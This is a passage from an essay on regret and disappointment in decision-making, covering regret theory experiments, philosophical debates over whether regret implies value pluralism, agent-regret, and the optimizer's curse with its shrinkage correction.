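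Repeating this for larger gaps gave the following median values, with the one-step gap set at 1.

| Gap in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured Q | 1 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 3.18 | 4.33 |
| Straight-line Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

From the second step onward, each step adds more than the one before, as a convex Q requires. But the first step adds nearly twice as much as the second, and even a five-step gap counts less than five times as much as a single step. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that people may not feel regret over small amounts, but they think it more plausible that participants started from a probability of 0.5 and didn't adjust it far enough.

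The results also varied a lot from person to person. Of the 82 students, the researchers excluded 26, most of them because they were extremely cautious. Among the remaining 56, Q was mostly convex for 30, mostly concave for 12 and mixed for 14. When the researchers measured the two-step gap again with larger amounts of money, it counted about 2.8 times as much as a one-step gap, instead of 1.5 times. Under regret theory, the two measurements should have agreed. One of the bets in the second measurement guaranteed at least €610, and participants may have treated anything below that as a loss.

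Even so, the median answers imply a cycle, but only by a tiny margin. They also predict the Allais pattern, with 54% of participants taking the certain 2,400 in the first choice and 64% taking the chance of 2,500 in the second. This is decent support for the idea that people compare options state by state, but weak support for a Q that is convex throughout.

### People who lean the other way

Newer experiments raise the possibility that people who do compare options state by state try to avoid frequent regrets rather than large ones. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the first option has a utility of 1, 2 and 3 in them while the second has 2, 3 and 1. Both options have the same results at the same odds, but the second is better by 1 in two of the states and the first is better by 2 in the third. A convex Q favours the first option, because one large regret outweighs two small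 ones. Someone who just likes to come out ahead as often as possible would pick the second.

Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, found that participants' choices, taken together, went against regret theory. This result came from a minority, and most participants didn't respond at all to how outcomes were paired. Loewenfeld's thesis, *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (2024), which includes this work, adds that sorting participants statistically into types revealed no group that behaved as regret theory predicts. *Correlation sensitivity* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2024), the plan for a follow-up experiment, offers two possible reasons for the minority's behaviour. They may give large gaps between outcomes less weight than their size would suggest, or they may choose whichever option is more likely to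 beat the other.

Day and Loomes (2010) found some preference cycles that matched regret theory and others that ran the opposite way, among the same participants. By 2015 Loomes saw regret as only one of many things people might consider when they compare two bets, along with the best and worst payoffs, how similar the bets are and whether the chance of winning is decent. He also argued that the same person may weigh these things differently from moment to moment, so a theory that predicts a single fixed answer will miss a good deal.

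There is some evidence that foreseen regret influences behaviour. In another talk at the session, the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg compared an ordinary Dutch state lottery with the Postcode Lottery, in which the winning number is a postcode, so people who don't buy a ticket can find out that they would have won. Anticipated regret predicted whether people expected to play the Postcode Lottery (a coefficient of 0.29). For the state lottery, the coefficient was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. These figures are only correlations, but they suggest that regret may matter more when people know they will learn about a particular prize they missed than when they compare columns in a table.

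### Paying to go in circles

Even if the theory described people perfectly, it might still be bad advice. The classic objection is that anyone with cyclic preferences can be exploited. Someone who has the preferences in the table above and holds the sure £4 should be willing to pay a penny to swap it for the £18 bet, another penny to swap that for the £8 bet, and a third to swap that for the sure £4. They now have what they started with, minus 3p, and the trader can begin again. Economists call this a money pump, and it is one of the standard arguments for transitivity.

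Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), reply that the person will not keep trading in a circle forever. The cycle comes from three separate choices, each between two options. But someone who has completed the cycle once knows that all three options are available, so what they would regret now depends on all three. Under Loomes and Sugden's extended theory, a person whose pairwise preferences cycle therefore can't be bankrupted by a trader who repeats the offers. The person could still lose the first 3p if the offers came as a surprise, but that is a much smaller problem.

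This reply requires a version of the theory for three or more options, and there is more than one. One version averages each option's advantage over each of the others. On the numbers above, the £18 bet then comes first with a score of 0.74, ahead of the £8 bet with 0.19. Another version takes the gap between each option's result and the best result available in each state, and raises it to the power of 1.5. The option with the lowest average comes first, which is the £8 bet with 5.29, ahead of the £18 bet with 5.75 and the sure £4 with 6.65.

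Both methods give the original rule when there are only two options, and both stop the pump, because each ranks all three at once. Yet they recommend different bets, and the two-option theory gives no basis for choosing between them. The right method presumably depends on what people dwell on afterwards. The second suits someone who looks back only at the best thing they missed, while something closer to the first suits someone who looks back at everything they turned down. Oddly, the averaging method favours the £8 bet in a straight choice between the two bets, but favours the £18 bet once the sure £4 is added, even though the chooser doesn't take the £4.

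Koch and colleagues defend the theory differently, by changing what counts as an outcome. For them, "£4 when I could have had the £18 bet" and "£4 when I could have had the £8 bet" are different outcomes, so someone who turns down the first and accepts the second is no more inconsistent than someone who likes soup in winter but not in summer. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over outcomes described in this fuller way can satisfy all the standard axioms, including transitivity; the cycle appears only when outcomes are described by money alone.

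But a consistent preference can still be a terrible one. Koch and colleagues discuss an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) in which someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. Suppose the player's utility function gives one point for surviving with the first gun when the second would have been fatal, and half a point for surviving with the second when the first would have been fatal. If the two results are independent, the first gun scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 0.119, and the second scores 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 0.071. By this utility function, the player should pick the first gun, even though it is more likely to kill them.

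Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers could make sense for a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail, since the judge might care more about the harm bail causes than about the crimes it prevents. That seems right, but it means consistency does very little to justify a preference. Someone who counts regret in a decision still has to explain why it deserves the weight they give it.

### Should an adviser leave it in?

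Loomes and Sugden argue that a chooser has to live with regret like any other consequence. Their argument doesn't depend on Q being convex or on people having cyclic preferences. If the experiments had shown that large regrets count for less than expected, a sensible chooser could still account for regret by using a different Q.

The view that foreseen regret should count depends on Q measuring a feeling. The experiments can't show that it does, because experimenters infer Q entirely from choices. Loewenfeld and Zheng point out that, when there are only two options, regret theory is a special case of salience theory, which doesn't involve regret. In salience theory, people pay too much attention, and so give too much weight, to states in which the two results are very different. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home because a dry day would be worth 12 may be avoiding a regret of 7, or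 may just be paying too much attention to the possibility of a dry day.

An adviser needs to know whether the walker would actually feel the regret. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that an adviser can use their method to separate a client's utility from the effect of regret, and then recommend an option on utility alone. For the walker, that means taking the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 5, against 4.8 for leaving it. If large gaps between outcomes merely grab the walker's attention, this is good advice, because it corrects a distortion without making the walker worse off. If the walker will spend a sunny afternoon miserable about the umbrella, the adviser has left out a real harm, and the walker may be better off leaving the umbrella at home and sometimes getting wet.

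## The view that regret is a fitting response to lost value

Loomes and Sugden count the walker's misery because the walker will feel it, whether or not it makes sense. Some philosophers think it can make sense, because someone who has missed something good has a reason to be sorry about it, much as someone who has lost a friend has a reason to grieve. They think this reason remains even if the person chose correctly and being sorry won't help.

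Hurka (1996), who defends this kind of regret, calls a feeling rational when it is "intrinsically appropriate", meaning that it suits its object. Such a feeling can still be worth avoiding. Grief is a fitting response to a death, but a surgeon should put it off until the operation is over. So regret could be fitting even if it is needless pain.

Johnson (1996) explains what is still odd about regretting a good choice. Suppose you take the most pleasant holiday on offer. It seems reasonable to be a little sorry about the almost equally pleasant one you turned down. But choosing that one would have been irrational, and it is hard to see how anyone could rationally regret not having done something irrational. Regret as a quantity is zero here because you took the best option, and philosophers disagree about whether any feeling of regret is fitting in such a case.

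### Whether the better option contains the worse one

Value monists hold that, at bottom, only one kind of thing is good, such as pleasure. Value pluralists hold that there are several, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams both used regret to argue for pluralism. Stocker's version, from a 1990 book, goes roughly as follows:

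1. It is rational to regret a forgone good only if the chosen option lacked something worthwhile that the forgone one had.
2. If there is only one kind of value, the better option has everything worthwhile that the worse one had, and more.
3. So if there is only one kind of value, nobody can rationally regret a forgone good after choosing a greater one.
4. But people sometimes can.
5. So there is more than one kind of value.

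Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, illustrates the argument with two choices. Someone who picks a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one has no reason to miss the medium one, because the large one fully makes up for it. The second choice, from Stocker, is between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Even if the beach makes for the better day, the sunbather misses out on philosophical understanding, which the extra pleasure doesn't replace.

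Stocker (1996) limits the argument to cases where a person could have taken the other option, believes they were right not to, and still rationally regrets it. He claims that regret requires several values in these cases, but accepts that a monist can regret a moment of weak will or being unable to give a friend more of some good.

But the argument may imply too many kinds of good. Johnson, who thinks it is a good argument, notes that a scholar who wrote the best paper they could might still regret not having written another. If rational regret always requires a different kind of good, each paper must be its own kind of good. Applying the same reasoning to other cases would "pulverize the good" into an endless number of kinds.

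### Ten units for one person or five for another

Hurka thinks the mistake is in the second step. Suppose pleasure is the only good, and you can give either 5 units of it to A or 10 units to B. You rightly choose B. But A now has nothing, and B's 10 units do not include the 5 that A would have had. If the choice had been between giving B 5 units and giving B 10, there would be nothing to regret, because the 10 units would include the 5.

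Hurka finds the same gap when one person chooses between pleasures at different times, or between pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. In each case the chooser misses a separate instance of the same kind of good.

On what Hurka calls the proportionality view, people should divide their feelings among good things according to how good each one is, and this determines how much regret is fitting. Before the choice, you should want both A and B to have their pleasure, but want B's more. Afterwards, you should be about twice as pleased for B as you are sorry for A. Hooker (1996) adds that, on Hurka's view, regret should also weaken as the chance of having had the missed good becomes more remote.

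The proportions are harder to apply when there are many options. Hurka writes that someone who chooses one holiday from ten ought to regret the other nine, though not to excess. If the chosen holiday is worth 10 and the others are worth 9 each, regretting each in proportion would add up to 81 units of regret against 10 of pleasure. That would be absurd, since the person could have taken only one of the nine. Remoteness doesn't justify much less regret if all ten holidays were readily available. Hurka gives other reasons for keeping regret small, but here they would have to justify a large reduction.

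McIntyre (1996) objects to Hurka's claim that we ought to regret lost value. Someone who books one of ten holidays and never thinks about the other nine again doesn't seem to have failed at anything. McIntyre suggests that whether regret is appropriate also depends on practical matters, including the context and consequences of the choice. This seems right, and Hurka can accept it without giving up much, because he only needs regret to be permissible to answer Stocker.

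### Two bagels and an unread book of stories

McIntyre also challenges the idea that people can't rationally regret missing a good they already have as part of a bigger one. Suppose someone eats two bagels and feels too full. They still think two were better than one, because one would not have been enough, but they slightly regret not stopping at one. Yet eating two bagels includes eating the first, so all they missed was stopping there, which is a fact about what came next and not about the first bagel itself.

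A monist can handle this case by describing the options more fully. One option was a bagel and a comfortable afternoon, and the other was two bagels and an uncomfortable afternoon. The second option lacks the pleasure of the comfortable afternoon, so there is a missing pleasure to regret. The example shows that Hurka needs to compare whole outcomes, but it doesn't show that regret requires a second kind of value.

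McIntyre's other example is harder to answer. A reader chooses an Edith Wharton novel over a collection of Wharton's short stories, correctly expecting more pleasure from the novel. The reader might still miss the pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. Hurka says this pleasure has a different character from the novel's. But a reader who values only pleasure seems to have no reason to care about its character, and McIntyre argues that it makes no sense to miss a feature one doesn't value.

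Being charmed by the idea of reading a story in one sitting could explain why the reader feels regret, but it wouldn't make the regret fitting, because being charmed by something is different from valuing it. Stocker draws this distinction in a discussion of weak will that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

Hurka could reply that the stories were better in one respect, even though the novel was better overall. McIntyre calls this "a kind of error", because it judges the stories while ignoring part of what matters. Hurka answers that pluralists do the same thing. Someone who chooses a greater pleasure over some lesser knowledge can say that the other option was better in terms of knowledge, but that also ignores part of what matters. If McIntyre's objection works, it works against both sides, though Hurka isn't sure whether it does.

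He also offers an account of regret that doesn't require the thought that the forgone option was better. Before choosing, the reader could want the outcome with the stories but not the novel, simply because it would be good. Afterwards, the reader can be sorry that this outcome didn't happen, while being more pleased about the one that did. On this account, the reader has reason to miss the pleasure of the stories because it was a pleasure, and doesn't need to value its character. The difference in character only shows that the novel didn't already supply that pleasure. This seems a good enough answer to McIntyre, as long as regret doesn't have to include the thought "that would have been better".

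### Whether Hurka has let in more values

Stocker agrees that it can be rational to regret A's missing pleasure, but thinks this is because A's pleasure and B's are different values. It would be silly, he says, to regret seeing *Fargo* at a cinema on 68th Street if you would have had exactly the same pleasure at the one on 83rd Street. Choosing between people is different because it matters in its own right who gets the pleasure. A theory that counted only the total couldn't justify regret about A. If Hurka's theory can, Stocker suspects that it gives separate weight to each person and is implicitly pluralist.

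Hurka replies that this makes Stocker's thesis that regret requires pluralism a tautology, since any theory that allows regret would count as pluralist for that reason. For Hurka, a theory counts as monist if it gives one explanation of why all good things are good, and Heathwood proposes a similar test. The pleasure of a morning coffee and the pleasure of completing a logic proof feel different, but a hedonist says that both are good because they are pleasures. The fact that one is a taste adds no more to this explanation than the day of the week does. By this test, someone who thinks A's 5 units and B's 10 are good for the same reason is a monist, and can still notice that A got nothing.

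But the cinema example shows that being a separate instance isn't enough to make regret fitting. Hurka needs to explain why a different person makes it fitting when a different street doesn't. A different time doesn't seem to be enough by itself either. If you would have enjoyed the film in just the same way on Wednesday, but slightly less than you did on Tuesday, there seems little reason to regret missing the Wednesday showing.

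Others accept that the chooser may be sorry to miss A, but deny that this is the regret Stocker had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if only pleasure matters morally, missing A's pleasure is not a moral loss, because it has already been weighed against B's greater pleasure. That is a fair point about moral regret, but it doesn't apply to the holidaymaker or the reader, whose choices weren't moral ones.

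Another reply, which Heathwood takes from Schaber (1999) and Klocksiem (2011), is that people confuse regretting their choice with regretting that they couldn't have both options. Heathwood doubts this, because it predicts that people would also feel they should regret not choosing the medium milkshake, and they don't. But few people want a second milkshake after a large one, so that example may only show that people didn't want both.

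Hurka is right that a better option doesn't always contain the worse one, even when there is only one kind of value, so the argument from regret to pluralism fails. Regretting the choice is less clearly the fitting response to the missing good. Someone who chose B over A can wish that A had been given something too without wishing, even slightly, that they had chosen A.

### When the forgone option was better after all

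In all these examples, the chooser took the better option and knew it. The walker under a clear sky has found out that they took the worse one and got 5 instead of 10. Stocker's argument doesn't apply to the walker, because it assumes that the chooser ended up with the greater good. Even someone who thinks there is only one kind of value can say that the walker is missing the other 5.

Someone who orders a large chocolate milkshake instead of a medium one has no reason to miss the medium one. But if the cups are opaque and the one marked "large" turns out to hold less, the customer has less milkshake than they could have had. They can be sorry about that even if chocolate milkshake is the only thing they value.

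On Hurka's view, discovering that a rejected option was better may change the fitting amount of regret less than one might expect. Suppose you chose a holiday worth 10 over one you thought was worth 9, and a friend who took the other holiday convinces you that it would have been worth 11. Regret measured as the shortfall from the best option rises from 0 to 1. But on the proportionality view, you should already have had 9 units of regret about the other holiday, and now you should have 11. The discovery matters mainly because your regret should now outweigh your pleasure in the holiday you took.

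So the walker has lost something on any theory of value. The remaining dispute is whether they should regret taking the umbrella or only lament how the day turned out.

In 1976, Williams distinguished agent-regret from the regret anyone can feel on hearing about a bad event, which is a wish that it had gone differently. A person can feel agent-regret "only towards his past actions", in the words quoted by *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* (2024). Holroyd, in *On regretting things I didn't do and couldn't have done*, recounts Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every care and still kills a child who runs into the road. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be strange if they felt only what a bystander felt.

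According to *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, agent-regret includes self-reproach and a desire to make amends, which look indefensible when the result was outside the person's control. The article defends the feeling as part of a social practice that helps people deal with bad moral luck. Although the walker did carry the umbrella, they harmed nobody, unlike the lorry driver, and have no amends to make, so this defence doesn't cover them.

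Some philosophers doubt that agent-regret is a distinct emotion. D'Arms and Jacobson call it "chimerical" in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023). R. Jay Wallace, whose view Holroyd discusses, thinks that the driver and the child's parents feel the same kind of regret, because the death damages things that matter deeply to all of them. Holroyd objects that the death would also damage the work of a road safety campaigner who had spent years trying to lower the speed limit there, but we wouldn't expect the campaigner to feel what the driver feels. If that is right, having done something yourself makes a difference, but it doesn't follow that it should when the only loss is a free hand on a walk.

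McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, holds that people should not regret a decision that was justified when they made it. By this rule, the walker may be sorry about how the day went but shouldn't regret taking the umbrella. Psychologists have made a similar distinction. *Regret in Decision Making* proposes that regret over a decision has two parts, self-blame for a poor choice and a feeling that comes from comparing outcomes. Because taking the umbrella was justified, the walker has grounds only for the second.

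But McQueen's rule seems to exclude a sensible thought, "I wish I had left the umbrella at home", which is about the walker's own act and involves no self-reproach. Whether this counts as regretting the act depends on what the wish commits the walker to. Wallace compares regret to an intention directed at the past, a settled view about what one would do if the choice were still open. The walker would leave the umbrella if they could go back knowing that the sky would clear, but would take it again if they knew only the forecast.

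Holroyd suggests limiting such commitments to things the person could actually do in similar circumstances. On that condition, the walker doesn't regret the decision, because tomorrow they will again have only a forecast. Williams described something similar in a person who deliberates well but is unlucky. They wish they had acted differently, in that they are sorry about the result, but they stand by their reasoning. This seems to describe the careful walker best. Their sorrow is fitting and can be about what they did, but it gives them no reason to disown the decision.

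### What a single scale leaves out

An agent with a utility function puts every outcome on one scale, but that doesn't make it a monist. Stocker points out that two goods need not be of the same kind just because we can compare them and always choose the greater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge, and who may rank them differently from day to day and want each for what it is. A utility function can record that person's ranking on any given day without treating the three as the same kind of good.

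Hurka's proportions, however, depend on where the utility scale puts its zero, and that choice is arbitrary. If A's pleasure has a utility of 5 and B's has 10, someone who chooses B should be twice as pleased as sorry. If we add 100 to both, the utilities are 105 and 110, so the chooser should be almost as sorry as pleased, even though their preferences haven't changed. This isn't a problem when the numbers measure pleasure, because having no pleasure is a natural zero. But a utility function that only represents preferences can't determine how an agent should divide its feelings between what it got and what it missed.

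The shortfall doesn't have this problem, because when the walker's utilities of 5 and 10 become 105 and 110, the gap is still 5. So an agent with a single scale can always tell when a forgone option turned out better, and can compare that loss with others on the same scale. But after a choice that turned out best, there is no shortfall, even if the agent gave up something it cared about. An agent that stored only the scores for the beach and the philosophy discussion would know which was higher, but to miss the understanding it gave up, it would also have to remember what the lower score was for.

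## The view that disappointment follows from selecting the best estimate

The walker expected the leaky umbrella to be worth 5 in the rain, but it was worth 3. If the walker had only one umbrella, that could be bad luck. But a walker who owned ten and always took the one that seemed best should expect to be disappointed, even if the walker's estimates were right on average. An umbrella can seem best because it is good or because the walker has overrated it, so picking the one that seems best favours overrated umbrellas as well as good ones.

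This kind of disappointment arises only when the chooser has to estimate what the options are worth. Someone who knows the exact odds and utilities, as in the original umbrella example, cannot overestimate an option's value.

### Three options worth nothing

Harrison and March (1984) wrote about "postdecision surprise", the value a chooser gets minus the value they estimated. A negative surprise is a disappointment. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who always take the option with the highest estimate should expect a negative surprise on average, even if their estimates are unbiased. They define an option's true value as the expected utility an analyst would calculate with unlimited time and money. For example, the estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when calculating the true value would cost millions.

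In their simplest example, three options are each worth 0. The analyst's estimate of each is off by a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are −0.4, 0.3 and 1.2, the analyst picks the third option, expects 1.2 and gets 0. Over many repetitions, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

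Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers options of any value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, and the winner's true value is at most as high as the best option's. Therefore

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, the disappointment, must average zero or more.

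The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in value, because errors are then less likely to make the wrong one look best. Smith and Winkler gave figures for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in their simulation made most of the disappointments too small. Their 2007 correction gives the correct figures.

| Gap between options (Δ) | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment, as first published | Expected disappointment, corrected |
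|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times in four but still gets an average of 0.54 less than expected.

Errors that affect every option equally don't cause this problem. An analyst comparing several ways to develop an oil field will probably use the same guess about the amount of oil for all of them. An error in that guess makes every plan look better or every plan look worse than it is, so choosing the plan with the highest estimate doesn't favour overestimates of the oil.

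In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the chooser expects too much from decisions that aren't bad in themselves. He recalls *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2007), which is about a planner who doesn't know which of many situations will arise and has to choose between two options in each. Errors in the estimates don't cancel out over these choices, because the planner selects the higher estimate every time. If both options are always worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the planner expects 0.56 from each situation and therefore 0.56 from the plan as a whole, however many situations it covers.

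These overestimates can be large. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated matching refugees to cities where they were likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no matching could do better than a random one. They still estimated employment gains of around 60% when they used a published evaluation method, which is within the 22–75% that researchers had estimated for refugee matching from real data. This doesn't show that the real gains are zero, and one of the research teams has begun rechecking its results with a method that avoids the problem. Its early findings are promising. But of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated the gain from a data-driven decision, 53 used methods open to the same error.

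### The runner-up nobody tests

In most real choices, the options differ in value. Suppose ten options have true values that average 0, and both the true values and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 and the second highest averages 1.00, so the winner's estimate averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 and the runner-up's averages 1.42. Half the variance in the estimates comes from error, so on average an option is worth half its estimate.

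| | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Runner-up | 1.42 | 0.71 |

The chooser takes the winner and learns that it is worth 1.09. They learn nothing more about the runner-up, so they still think it is worth 1.42. The runner-up now seems better than the winner by 0.33, though on average it is worse by 0.38. Warren (2022), in *Researchers have identified a "hidden source of regret"*, gives the example of a diner who orders the steak after nearly ordering the salmon. The steak is only OK, and the diner wishes they had ordered the salmon, which might have been just as disappointing.

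This regret involves a false belief, unlike the regret of the walker who can see that the sky is clear. The diner thinks the salmon would have been better because they have corrected their estimate of the dish they ate but not their estimate of the salmon. They may still be right, since in the ten-option example the runner-up is better than the winner a little over a third of the time.

### Blurred faces and job candidates

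In *The One That Got Away*, Feiler and Müller-Trede (2022) tested whether people make this mistake. They predicted that people would regret a choice more if they never saw how the runner-up turned out. This goes against earlier findings that seeing a better forgone outcome increases regret, but those findings don't rule out the prediction, since someone who can't see the forgone outcome may imagine a better one.

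*New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) reports that the researchers' first study had 800 adults use a mock dating app. Each participant saw nine blurred photographs, picked the two faces that seemed most attractive, and then chose one of them. Everyone saw their chosen face unblurred, but only some participants, selected at random, also saw the runner-up unblurred. Those who did not see the runner-up unblurred felt more regret, and they expected it to be more attractive than the other group found it to be. The two groups rated their chosen faces about the same, so the difference in regret did not come from a worse result.

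The second study, with 599 adults, tested the same idea with job candidates. Participants played a recruiter at a consulting firm and had a financial incentive to hire well. They saw interview and test scores for ten candidates and knew that the scores were an imperfect guide to ability. They shortlisted two, hired one, and learned that person's true ability. Some also learned the true ability of the other shortlisted candidate, while others only saw that candidate's original scores again. Those who saw only the scores felt more regret.

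In the third study, 150 adults estimated the rejected candidate's true ability. Their estimates were too high on average, and those who gave higher estimates felt more regret. This was only a correlation, and it could arise partly because people who already felt regret imagined a better candidate.

The fourth study deals with that problem. After 197 adults had made their choice, the researchers gave some of them the best possible estimate of the rejected candidate's ability based on the scores. These participants felt less regret than the others. Since the researchers changed only what people believed about the rejected candidate, this is good evidence that overestimating that candidate causes some of the regret.

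It is less clear how far this applies outside these experiments. The participants were mostly white Americans recruited online, and they had little reason to care about a stranger's face or an imaginary employee. Müller-Trede (2022), in *When hiring, don't regret the one that got away*, applies the finding to high-stakes decisions, and mentions the university someone nearly attended and the first love they didn't marry. People usually know less about those alternatives than about the lives they chose, so the explanation is plausible. But they have years to hear news of that university or person, which may correct their estimates or give them a real reason for regret.

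People seem to overestimate the option they pick. In an experiment described in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, people looked at listing sheets from recent house sales and picked the house they thought had sold for the most. They overestimated the price of that house, compared with how they estimated a single house assigned to them at random. In a later experiment, people overestimated the houses they would go on to choose even before they had chosen them, which suggests that they weren't just justifying their choice to themselves. These experiments come from Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova's *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (2018), which also reports that the overestimates were larger when the options were numerous, close in value or hard to assess, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

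High expectations of the chosen option may also increase regret directly. *Investor regret* (2012) describes research in which investors felt more regret the further their returns fell below what they expected, and a similar result among 372 managers. Disappointment and regret are different, but a chooser who expected less might feel less of both.

### Cutting every estimate in half

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some suspicion before choosing. The chooser starts with a prior, a view of how much options of this kind are usually worth and how widely they vary, and moves each estimate towards the prior average. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed and independent, the formula is

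revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

where α = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of true values)²)

In the ten-option example, both standard deviations are 1, so α is 1/2, and the prior average is 0. The chooser therefore halves every estimate. The winner's estimate falls from 2.18 to 1.09, which is what the winner is worth on average, so the expected disappointment is zero. The runner-up's estimate falls from 1.42 to 0.71, so the runner-up no longer seems better than the winner once the winner's value is known.

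If the prior is right, the halved estimates stay correct on average even when the chooser picks the highest one. A reader of lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), a post on LessWrong, objected that halving only produces a new set of estimates with the same problem. The original estimates are unbiased in the sense that options truly worth 1 have an average estimate of 1. But the chooser sees only the estimates, and options estimated at 2 are worth 1 on average, which is the value that halving gives them.

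Halving every estimate doesn't change their order, so the chooser still takes the same option. This fits Gelman's point that the choice was fine and only the expectation was wrong. But correcting the estimates can change the choice when some are less reliable than others. Another reader of lukeprog's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box marked 60 gets 15 fewer coins than they expected and 5 fewer than they could have had.

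*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulates a similar choice between charities. The charities' true effects average 0 lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for well-studied charities and 200 for speculative ones, so the formula gives an α of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. It therefore reduces an estimate of 250 for a well-studied charity to 200, and an estimate of 600 for a speculative one to only 120.

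With 15 charities of each type, a speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, but the best-looking well-studied charity was usually the better choice. After the correction, a donor would pick a well-studied charity 90% of the time and choose correctly between the two front-runners 75% of the time. A donor who took the highest raw estimate would deserve more blame than the walker with the umbrella, because a better choice was available on the same information.

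### Where the prior comes from

The correction is only as good as the prior behind it. If the analyst in the ten-option example thinks the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, they will attribute too much of the variation in the estimates to real differences between the options. They will multiply each estimate by 0.875, expect 1.90 from the winner, and still be disappointed by 0.82 on average. The analyst can also be too pessimistic. If the options average 1 and the analyst thinks they average 0, halving the winner's estimate gives 1.59 when the option is worth 2.09, so it will usually turn out better than expected. Neither mistake changes which of the ten they choose, but a mistake about which estimates are less reliable could.

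titotal points out that charity evaluators can hardly ever check their estimates against the truth. Where they have good enough data to do so, there is usually little uncertainty left to correct. The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't make an explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, partly because of these difficulties, and believes that its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem. It does multiply the estimated benefits of deworming programmes by 0.13, because they rest almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks that a full correction on top of this would penalise the same lucky result twice, but doubts that scrutiny is enough if some programmes remain much more uncertain than others.

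Companies that run thousands of similar experiments can estimate a prior from past results. Even then, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that these corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the results were selected because they looked good. Their method, developed at Meta, adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In a fuller version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that it beat existing methods in simulations and on Meta's own data, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

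Someone choosing a house or a job has no such record. In the Tuck article, Feiler advises them to choose the option that looks best and then expect less from it. That is sensible when they know each option about equally well. Otherwise, they should also be warier of the one they know least about.

### The better option that was really there

Even a perfect correction leaves some regret in the numerical sense. In the ten-option example, the truly best option is worth 1.54 on average and the chosen one 1.09, so the expected regret is 0.45. Halving the estimates doesn't reduce it, because the chooser still takes the same option.

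Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show exactly how regret and disappointment are related. The amount by which the winner falls short of its estimate equals the amount by which that estimate exceeds the best option's true value, plus the regret. On average, in this example,

1.09 = (2.18 − 1.54) + 0.45

In Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options, the expected disappointment is 0.85, but the regret is always zero because no option is better than the one chosen.

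Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments that compare treatments, and found that no method was best for every purpose. Corrected estimates were often better for predicting how well the winning treatment would do. But uncorrected averages were best for minimising regret whenever the treatments really differed, because regret depends only on which treatment is picked.

So a recruiter who has allowed for the optimizer's curse may get what they expected from the person they hired and still learn that a rejected candidate was better. Lower expectations would not have prevented that loss, but better information before the choice might have. If the errors in the ten-option example had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the expected regret would fall from 0.45 to 0.16.

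## The view that dissatisfaction is a learning signal

The recruiter who hired the second-best candidate needed better estimates, and one way to improve them is to find out how the rejected options turned out. Some researchers think the purpose of dissatisfaction is to help people learn from such comparisons. Seeing that another option did better hurts, so people notice it, remember it and choose differently next time. On this view, dissatisfaction with a sound choice can improve the next one.

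Dissatisfaction can only work as a learning signal if there is something to learn. Suppose the walker knows that the chance of rain is 0.6 every day, but regrets carrying the umbrella on each dry day and so leaves it at home the next day. Leaving it has an expected utility of 4 instead of 5, and four days in ten follow a dry one, so the walker's average falls from 5 to 4.6. A walker who has just moved to the area and doesn't know how often it rains can learn from dry days, because each one is evidence that the umbrella may not be worth carrying.

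### Watching the other wheel

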